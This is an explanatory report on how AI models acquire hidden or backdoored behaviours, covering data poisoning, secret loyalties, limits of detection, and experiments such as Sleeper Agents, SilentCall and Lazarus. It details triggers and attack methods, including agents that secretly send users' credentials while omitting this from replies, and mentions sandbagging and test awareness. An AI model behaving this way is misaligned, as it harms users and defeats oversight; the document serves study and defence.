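# Government and industry responses to deceptive or backdoored AI models: testing, disclosure and liability

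## Hidden behaviours in AI models and who can put them there

A hidden behaviour in an AI model is one that ordinary testing does not reveal. The model answers questions, writes code and refuses dangerous requests as expected until a certain word, date or situation triggers different behaviour. Someone may have planted the behaviour, or training may have produced it without anyone intending it. Governments and companies have begun to respond with tests, disclosure duties and liability rules, all of which depend on what anyone can show about a given model.

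### How a model gets its behaviour

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so a reviewer can in principle read what it will do. An AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between the units. During training, a program runs the model on a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), developers usually collect and clean data, "pre-train" the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and then refine it on smaller datasets chosen for a purpose ("post-training"). Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. They exist only in its weights, which number in the hundreds of billions or more in the largest models.

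Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often by someone other than the developer (the organisation that trained it). A medical company might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. This is much cheaper than building a leading system from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues say costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models for about $10,000. Fine-tuning changes the weights set during the original training, so a fine-tuner can add behaviours as well as skills.

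Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, which lets other software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced open-weight models trail the best closed models by only several months. Outsiders can examine the inside of an open-weight model, and they can also change a copy and pass it on.

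### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted in a model and that a trigger activates. The trigger can be a word, date, context or other input. For example, a coding model might write login pages that check passwords properly throughout testing. But when the file already contains a certain phrase, such as the name of one bank's internal software, the model writes a page that looks the same and leaves out a check, so anyone who knows about the gap can get in. A tester who never uses the phrase would see the model working properly.

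Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the idea as a rule with two branches. In simplified form, with T equal to 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 when it does not:

P(action | situation) = P_malicious(action | situation) if T(situation) = 1
P(action | situation) = P_benign(action | situation) if T(situation) = 0

The "situation" includes the user's input, any documents and tools available to the model, its stored memory and the settings of the software around it. An attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to stay as useful as before, and accidental activations to be rare. The trigger can be an odd string of characters, but it can also be a pairing of two ordinary terms, a date, the presence of a particular tool, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. There are far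 too many possible combinations to try one by one.

Several other attacks can look like a backdoor from outside. In describing its backdoor scanner, Microsoft distinguishes poisoned weights from tampering with the code that runs them, which is ordinary malware of the kind malware scanners are meant to detect. Matsuoka adds dormant instructions in an agent's memory or plugins, malicious web pages and emails that hijack a clean model while it is in use, and hosting companies that keep the data users send them. Any of these could result in the same stolen file, but an investigator would have to look in a different place for each.

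### Three origins

An attacker outside the developer can plant a hidden behaviour through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Much pre-training data comes from the public internet, so the attacker needs no access to the company. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the policy institute IAPS, call this a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. They cite one real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and DeepSeek's R1 model, after training on it, would drop its safety rules for users who knew how to ask. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.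 An outsider can also fine-tune a backdoor into an open-weight model and upload the result, or break into a server and replace the legitimate weights with poisoned ones.

An insider, or the developer itself, could plant a hidden behaviour. Most post-training data is private, which keeps strangers out, but employees can study the filters and write poisoned examples that pass. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers have hands-on access to the weights and attract less notice. Such a person might plant a secret loyalty, a disposition to advance one party's interests covertly, with or without a trigger. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call that party the "principal" and give a hostile state and an AI company executive as examples.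 They also point to a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Whether this counts as a secret loyalty is debatable. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises their paper, defines a secret loyalty as one that someone caused intentionally and did not disclose, and the model's habit alone does not prove intent.

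Training can produce hidden behaviours that nobody intended. A model can learn a goal that fits its training examples but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. If it then misleads its developers, testers or users about what it does or can do, it is a deceptive model, whether or not anyone planted the behaviour. Triggers can also arise without an attacker planting them. In one example from *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), StarCoder, a model for programmers, correctly described a piece of code as closing an item. When the researchers replaced the name "id" in the code with "jupyter_eid", StarCoder described it as opening a project.

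Tests of DeepSeek-R1 by the security company CrowdStrike show how hard it can be to tell these origins apart. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 different descriptions of who the code was for, five times each, and had another language model grade the answers. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time with no such description and 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This resembles the coding example above, but the effect is much weaker. The rate rose by about eight percentage points, whereas a planted backdoor might fire almost every time. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It guessed that training for political conformity had given the model negative associations with certain topics,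 which then affected its code, but said it lacked the information to know.

The origin of a hidden behaviour matters a great deal for blame. If a stranger poisoned training data on a public website, the developer is also a victim, and the dispute will be over whether it took reasonable care with its data. If an executive ordered the backdoor, the company looks like the wrongdoer. If nobody intended the behaviour, blame is likely to depend on what the developer could have foreseen.

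The origin of a hidden behaviour often makes no difference to detection, because in each case the tester is looking for weights that nearly always produce one behaviour but produce another in rare conditions. CrowdStrike had R1's weights and sent it 30,250 prompts, but could still only guess at the cause. Most evidence about the cause is outside the model, in records of data and access. A partial exception is Microsoft's finding that backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, since an accidental behaviour would presumably have no such examples behind it. A model's country of origin is poor evidence either way. Matsuoka refuses to treat it as a risk category, because a fine-tuner, a repackager or a compromised download service anywhere could have made the change.

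### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by purpose into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests. A sabotaged model might reason badly or waste computing power. Routine performance tests should detect this fairly easily, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone would spend heavily on sabotage today. They are mainly concerned with subversion, which they divide into three grades.

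Systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, is the mildest hidden behaviour. It shows up throughout the model's answers, so an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions. Removing it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

Basic backdoors come next. They stay dormant during evaluation, and attackers can already build them.

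Banerjee and Aarne regard sophisticated secret loyalties as the most serious long-term threat. A model with such a loyalty schemes for its principal across many situations, needs no trigger and adapts to avoid discovery. It differs from a model with a basic backdoor mainly in being more capable. The same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one something closer to a strategy. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for this but might acquire them soon. Matsuoka's survey, which runs to August 2026, already includes incidents in which AI agents crossed security boundaries on their own, but none in which a dormant implant led to widespread destruction.

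Lamerton and Roger (2026) define "secret loyalty" more broadly. Their paper, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, places backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum, according to how wide a range of circumstances triggers the behaviour. They trained small open-weight models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when users already held extreme views that would help that politician, and to act as normal assistants with everyone else. Researchers have therefore already produced a narrow loyalty of this kind in the laboratory, but the scheming kind is still a forecast.

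### The parties between training data and victim

A model passes through many hands before it harms anyone, and each party sees a different part of it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data publisher (a website, code repository or data vendor) | Its own material and, often, who edited it | Whether someone has tampered with that material |
| Developer | Training data, training records, weights, test results | Almost everything, if its own staff are honest |
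| Fine-tuner | Its own data; the weights too, if the model is open-weight | Its own data, and how behaviour changed after fine-tuning |
| Hosting site | The uploaded files and the account that uploaded them | Malware, file integrity and some signs of poisoned weights |
| Deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use in a product or service) | Behaviour and logs in its own product; weights only if the model is open-weight | Behaviour in its own setting, and what the model has permission to do |
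| User | The outputs | Individual answers, given the skill and the time |

The developer can see more of the training data than anyone else, but even it cannot read all of it. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poisoned text an attacker would need to publish to get enough past a filter. In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents of about 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly 287,000 tokens in all, were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must publish a thousand times as much, 287 million tokens, which is still only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model with five trillion weights, when the largest in the experiment had 13 billion, so it is an illustration more than a forecast. It also leaves out the good data that a strict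 filter would remove.

Hosting sites and deployers further down the supply chain depend heavily on provenance, the documented origin of a model and its data and every change made since. They can compare a file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match rules out a swapped or altered copy, but not poisoning during training, because the developer's own file would also be affected.

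The deployer knows the least about where a model came from but has the most control over the damage it can do. Matsuoka points out that a model running on a machine cut off from the network cannot send secrets anywhere, even if its weights contain a backdoor, while a clean model can do serious harm if it has access to too many passwords. Good results in a chat window also don't show that the same model is safe with access to email and files. CrowdStrike therefore advises companies to test coding assistants in the environment where they will be used, and not to rely on generic benchmarks. The people harmed may not be users of the model. For example, if a bank's contractor relies on a backdoored coding model, the bank's customers could lose their money.

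### What testers can look at

A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test also examines its weights or internal activity. The choice between them often depends more on access than on method. Anyone can run white-box tests on an open-weight model, but only the developer and those it gives access can run them on a closed one. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files, so it does not work on models available only through an API. Any test can also produce false positives, which here means flagging clean models as backdoored. A test that produces many false positives is of little use to a buyer choosing among hundreds of models.

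A model's behaviour can also depend on the test itself. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which can make a dangerous model look harmless. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can allow it to behave well only during the test. An attacker can get much the same effect in a model that doesn't recognise tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when two triggers appear together, one of them a company name or government phrase that no laboratory test would contain. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment with planted backdoors showed that later safety training may not remove them.

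This leaves governments and industry with three questions. The first is what someone must test before a model goes into use, and how much access they need to test it. The second is what developers and others in the supply chain must disclose, and to whom. They can disclose it in a system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, tests and risks) or in a notice after something has gone wrong. The third is who pays when a hidden behaviour that none of them detected causes harm.

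## What mathematics says about finding an unknown trigger

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to run the model on many inputs and check the outputs. If every output is fine, the tester can use elementary probability to work out how much they have learned about the model.

### How much a clean set of tests proves

Let p be the probability that a test input contains the trigger. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

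(1 − p)^n

A tester who wants a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once needs this to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A trigger that appears in one input in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests to find. The formula also works in reverse. If 10,000 tests find nothing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. That still leaves a lot of room in a busy product: a model that answers a million requests a day could meet its trigger 300 times a day. Nor does the result mean that the model has a 95% chance of being clean. It only limits how common the trigger can be.

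Random testing quickly becomes impractical as triggers get rarer. A trigger made of eight random lower-case letters and digits is one of 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possible strings. A tester trying such strings at random would need about 8.5 trillion attempts for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take nearly 270 years at a thousand attempts a second. Even this assumes that the tester knows the trigger's length and which characters it uses.

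The bound also assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the mix the model will receive in use, so 10,000 variations on 50 prompts provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate prompts. The tester must also notice the bad behaviour. If the backdoor fires on half of the inputs that contain the trigger, and the grader spots half of the resulting flaws, the bound on p rises fourfold, to 0.12%. If the model detects the test and behaves differently, the bound may not hold.

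An attacker can make the test inputs unrepresentative by choosing a trigger that no tester is likely to use. The trigger can also be rare in ordinary use, because the attacker can supply it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which foreign agents working inside target companies put a passphrase into the companies' code, where a backdoored coding model will read it. Ten million clean tests on ordinary code would provide almost no evidence against such a backdoor. Random testing is more useful against hidden behaviours that arose by accident, because nobody chose their triggers to avoid the tests.

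### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testers can do better than random sampling by following up odd outputs or examining the weights for signs of tampering. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical test will find the backdoor. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the sample will not include the altered ones.

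"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h′ a model from the backdooring procedure. A detector A examines a model and outputs 1 if it classes the model as backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector,

| Pr[A(h′) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] | is negligible.

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and a difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any such power. In practice, the detector would flag clean models about as often as backdoored ones, so its results would be useless. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for black-box tests, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests of the complete model.

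The black-box theorem applies to classifiers from any training procedure. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that these one-way functions exist, but digital signatures depend on them. Under this assumption, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. A tester who reads the weights might notice an addition to the model but still could not trigger it.

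The white-box theorems apply to far fewer models. They cover two types of network with one hidden layer between input and output, random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks. Both start from randomly chosen weights. The proof for the Fourier networks holds if no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proof for the ReLU networks holds if no efficient algorithm can find a fully connected group hidden in a large random graph. In both cases the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so an auditor who checked the data and the code would find nothing wrong.

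*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to some networks with many layers, and to detectors with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner make large changes to an input while barely changing the output, which could help something harmful pass as harmless. If the first layer turns n numbers into m numbers, any detector's hit rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million numbers in and a hundred out, that is about one percentage point. The result requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses its input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs within a limited range.

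Large language models are not built this way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension to some language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that they call far from practical. They also point out that someone without the key to the 2022 backdoor for Fourier networks can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's. The theorems therefore do not prove that anyone could hide a useful backdoor this well in a current chatbot, but if their assumptions hold, they rule out an efficient test that works on every possible model.

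### Where the attacker faces limits too

An attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position than one who controls the training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who teach the model which inputs are triggers only through the labels on poisoned examples. If 500 labelled examples are enough to teach the model this rule, a defender with 500 examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

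The defender needs the weights and a supply of triggered inputs. Before the backdoor is used, the attacker may be the only one who has such inputs. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after an incident, when logs may contain enough examples to work out the rule and block new variants. It does not protect against an insider who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers.

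A defender could also wait for the trigger to arrive and try to recognise it then. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat this as a game. The attacker picks a model, a trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker then alters the model so that its answer changes on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender sees a model and one input, and must decide whether the input triggers a backdoor. An efficient defence exists if the model is of a type that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, because the defender can predict the normal answer and compare it with the actual one. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for programs in general. The positive result also depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who can choose the trigger, as real attackers usually can, could easily insert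 an undetectable backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to handwashing. People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and washing does no harm if there were none. The paper credits the comparison to Or Zamir, who co-authored the 2022 theorems. Two of his co-authors on that work, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, also worked on the 2024 paper.

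The method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition and subtraction gives wrong answers on 15% of questions, scattered at random. To get 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 13, and asks the program for 27 + 13 and 45 − 13, then for the sum of the two results, 40 + 32. The program never has to compute 27 + 45 directly. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

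Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models with errors planted by an attacker. When the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input, runs the model on both, and uses the outputs to calculate the answer for the original input. Each point on its own is a typical random input, so the model will almost certainly handle it properly. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, whereas training a new linear model would take more data as the variables increase. However, the basic method can magnify the model's ordinary errors roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

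Versions of the method exist for answers that nearly follow a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. All of them need a model that is accurate on average, which the defender can easily check with random samples. They also need the correct answers to have the right mathematical form, which the defender usually has to assume. Nobody has shown that good answers to a coding request or a legal question have such a form. The method also has to take fewer resources than training a clean model, or there is no reason to use it.

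The 2022 paper had already proposed a simpler treatment, adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that this works only if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the trigger larger.

### Making several models agree

Zamir also co-wrote a proposal for using several models at once. In consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) set out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, the user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates how likely each of the k models was to give that answer. It then accepts the answer with probability

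(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the algorithm rejects an answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. For example, there might be three models, two of them assumed safe. If all three would give an answer with probability 0.2, the algorithm always accepts that answer. If a backdoored model would produce a piece of vulnerable code with probability 0.3 and the other two would each produce it with probability one in a million, the algorithm accepts the code about once in every 100,000 times it comes up.

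Kalai and colleagues prove that their method's risk of giving an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest of its k models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even if nobody can recognise an unsafe answer. To defeat the method with a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models. That is hard if the models have separate origins, but models trained on the same poisoned web pages might well share a trigger.

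But the system sometimes refuses to answer. How often it does so depends on the overlap between the safe models, meaning the total probability they share across all possible answers. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9^R. Raising R from 10 to 40 lowers that limit from 35% to about 1.5%, but makes the bound on risk four times as high. For long free-form text, the overlap can be tiny even between harmless models, so the system would almost always refuse. Yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers are more promising. The user also needs each model's output probabilities, and the risk adds up over repeated questions.

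In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling returned none of the doctored images for 30 prompts. With R = 1 it gave no image for 37% of prompts, and with R = 4 it always gave one. By the 3/n rule, 30 clean results only show that the failure rate is below about 10%, and the researchers had deliberately kept the attack simple. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for refusing too often and argues that it becomes much less secure when an adversary controls the unsafe models. The proof already allows those models to behave in any way, so the criticism is presumably about how close an adversary can push the risk to the bound.

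### What a testing standard can ask for

A standard can reasonably require testers to state how many inputs they used, where the inputs came from, what access they had, and what they counted as a failure, and to claim no more than their search supports. An acceptable claim might be that 10,000 inputs sampled from a bank's customer enquiries produced no failures, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of such enquiries would produce a failure that the grader could notice. For planted triggers, testers should separately state which kinds they looked for and how often the same method had found backdoors planted by researchers.

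No standard can reasonably require proof that a model has no backdoor. More tests would not provide that proof, and the white-box theorems show that even full access to the weights would not always provide it. A developer that certified a model as free of backdoors would be claiming something it could not know. Whether it could escape liability by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect is a separate legal question. Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty may never be possible, and recommend auditing models before use, monitoring them in use and blocking harmful actions.

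A standard could also call for evidence about how the model was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the client supplied or that several independent servers generated together. This would block the attacks in their white-box theorems, but producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. The client must also be able to specify the whole training procedure in advance, and most organisations that buy an AI model do so because they lack that expertise.

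## Experiments that planted hidden behaviours and tried to remove them

The theorems leave open how well a backdoor can hide in the language models people actually use. Researchers have studied this by planting backdoors in such models. Because they know the trigger, they can measure how often the hidden behaviour appears, whether ordinary tests detect it, and whether further training removes it.

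### "Sleeper Agents" and the limits of safety training

The best-known of these experiments is Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents", which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to behave normally unless a cue appeared in the prompt, and to produce harmful output when it did. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such cue, the year stated in the prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives another, a marker suggesting that the model was in deployment. With either cue, a model could behave well in the laboratory and badly after release.

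Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
- Adversarial training searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour, then trains the model to respond properly to them.

The backdoors resisted all three, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind Microsoft's backdoor scanner.

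The first two methods probably fail because training changes a model's weights in response to its errors on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the backdoored model already gives good answers, so training does little to change the weights that carry the backdoor. Adversarial training searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour, but it faces the search problem described in the previous section. It can correct only what the search finds, so the backdoor may remain if the search finds only other bad prompts.

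The experiment showed that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training. Because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the result gives little indication of how often training produces such behaviour by accident. They also controlled the training, which few outside attackers would. Later experiments have therefore tested how little access an attacker needs, and what a backdoor can do in a model that takes actions as well as writing text.

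Triggers have become more realistic too. Pallakonda and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Price and colleagues in which the triggers were news headlines from after the model's training data ended. A test written before those events could not have included the trigger.

### Why 250 documents matter more than a percentage

An outsider who can only publish text on the internet has much less control than Hubinger and colleagues had. Earlier studies of data poisoning during pre-training assumed such an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison.

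Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, received half or twice that amount.

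The researchers tried to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

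The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne used a lower figure, 287,000, in their filter calculation, but the difference hardly affects their result. The table below shows what a fixed number of poisoned documents means for attackers and defenders. The last two rows are simple calculations that assume every document is as long as the average poisoned one.

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
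|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Poisoned documents needed if the attack took 0.1% of the data | about 7,000 | about 155,000 |
| Random documents to read for a 95% chance of meeting one of the 250 | about 86,000 | about 1.9 million |

If attackers had to poison 0.1% of the training documents, a reviewer who read 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of reading at least one poisoned document, however large the training set. But when a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, the reviewer must read more to have the same chance, in proportion to the size of the training set, while the attacker's work stays the same as models grow. The reviewer must also recognise the poisoned document.

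Souly and colleagues suggest that diluting poisoned data with clean data does little to protect larger models because they learn more from each example. Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviours from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it during pre-training, without fine-tuning. It is also conspicuous and fairly harmless. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant subtle security flaws or a secret loyalty, or that the same number would be enough for models hundreds of times larger.

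Two smaller experiments suggest that the pattern extends beyond gibberish. In the first, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in training. In the second, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, and the model kept refusing when the trigger was similar but incorrect.

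The German experiment also tested whether more training on clean data would remove the backdoor. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps (updates of the weights), and it slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. In one version, the backdoor faded quickly at first but was later stronger than in another version where it had started fading more slowly. Souly and colleagues drew no general rule because they had only three versions to compare.

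### Backdoors in models that use tools

A backdoored chatbot can give a bad answer, but someone may read that answer before acting on it. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, open files or send data. Its instructions to that software are called tool calls, and a harmful tool call can do damage before anyone reads the agent's reply.

*SilentCall*, by researchers at the company Armada, tested this in September 2026. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen models, with four and eight billion weights, on a mixture of clean and poisoned conversations about programming tasks. The finished models did the work properly until the system date reached 2026. After that they still did the work, but also ran a command to send the user's credentials to an outside address. (The address did not exist, so no data could leak.)

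The best evidence that the poisoned data caused this behaviour comes from "clean twins", models the researchers trained in the same way but without the poisoned conversations. The clean twins never issued the malicious command. The poisoned models issued it on at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests and on no more than 0.6% of untriggered ones. Under normal settings, none of the poisoned models' replies mentioned the command. When the researchers showed the original model the same command and its result, over 90% of its replies mentioned the upload, so the omission came from the training. The poisoned models learned it from replies that left the command out, without being rewarded for it.

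Ordinary evaluation did not reveal the poisoning. On 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models' average was within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. The smaller ones scored about six points lower, but a buyer could not treat that drop as a sign of poisoning, because clean fine-tuning can also lower scores. Safety benchmarks did not reveal it either, and on one of them the poisoned models scored higher than their clean counterparts.

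In 161 further runs on the smaller model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but it also shows that 250 is not a universal threshold. Training records might not reveal a backdoor. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random starting point, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, but the final training error was almost identical, so a developer checking the error curves would have noticed nothing.

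Three of the four detection methods that Pallakonda and colleagues tried did work.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones | Every malicious call was the same command |
| Making the model's output more random | The weights, and a way to recognise the malicious call | At the most random setting, the call appeared on 2–4% of untriggered requests, and never in the clean twins | The researchers knew which command to look for |
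| Measuring how far the weights had moved from the original | The original model and the training method, to make a clean twin | Poisoned models had moved about 1.5 and 2.2 times as far as their clean twins | A publisher can misstate its training method |
| Safety benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean twin | No reliable difference | They measure average behaviour |

Making the output more random partly solves the search problem in the previous section, because the hidden behaviour occasionally appears without its trigger and the tester does not have to guess it. If the behaviour appears in 2% of responses, about 150 ordinary requests would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the tester still has to recognise it. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact command they had planted, and did not test the method on others.

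Checking tool calls is more practical for most deployers because it requires no access to the model's weights. A small classifier screened every call and passed the most suspicious to a larger language model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified the call. The classifier alone flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. The second stage cut this to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second per call. These rates count false alarms per call, not per model, so an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still cause about 17 false alarms daily. The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because it came from one command repeated in thousands of conversations. The experiment also covered only one trigger and two sizes of one model family, both small by current standards.

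Two months later, Microsoft researchers described a related risk in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). An attacker can compromise the post-training of a coding agent by poisoning either the dataset or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights. This can let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer, which is known as remote code execution. A company that fine-tunes its own coding agent therefore has to trust both the model it starts from and the data it adds.

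### Lazarus and the editing of finished models

All of these attacks work through training. Lazarus, a technique Microsoft published in November 2026, instead plants a backdoor by editing a finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the network's calculating units, was enough. A large model has many neurons that are rarely active. The researchers altered a few of these so that they responded to a trigger and made the model output an attacker's command. Because the altered neurons do almost nothing in normal use, the model still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

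TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one demonstration of a backdoor in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model with eight billion weights. The agent was repairing a web server and worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned the trigger, a "connection refused" message, and the agent told the computer to download and run an outside script. Such error messages are common in everyday programming, so the victim could set off the backdoor without further help from the attacker. The technical paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), also reports that the attack carries over to the different command formats agents use.

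The attacker does need to be able to change the stored weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways in. A company that uses only models it trains itself could therefore still be a victim. The attack may also be starting to require less skill. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind the work, asked Anthropic's Claude to investigate whether anyone could backdoor a model without retraining it, and Claude worked out much of the technique by itself.

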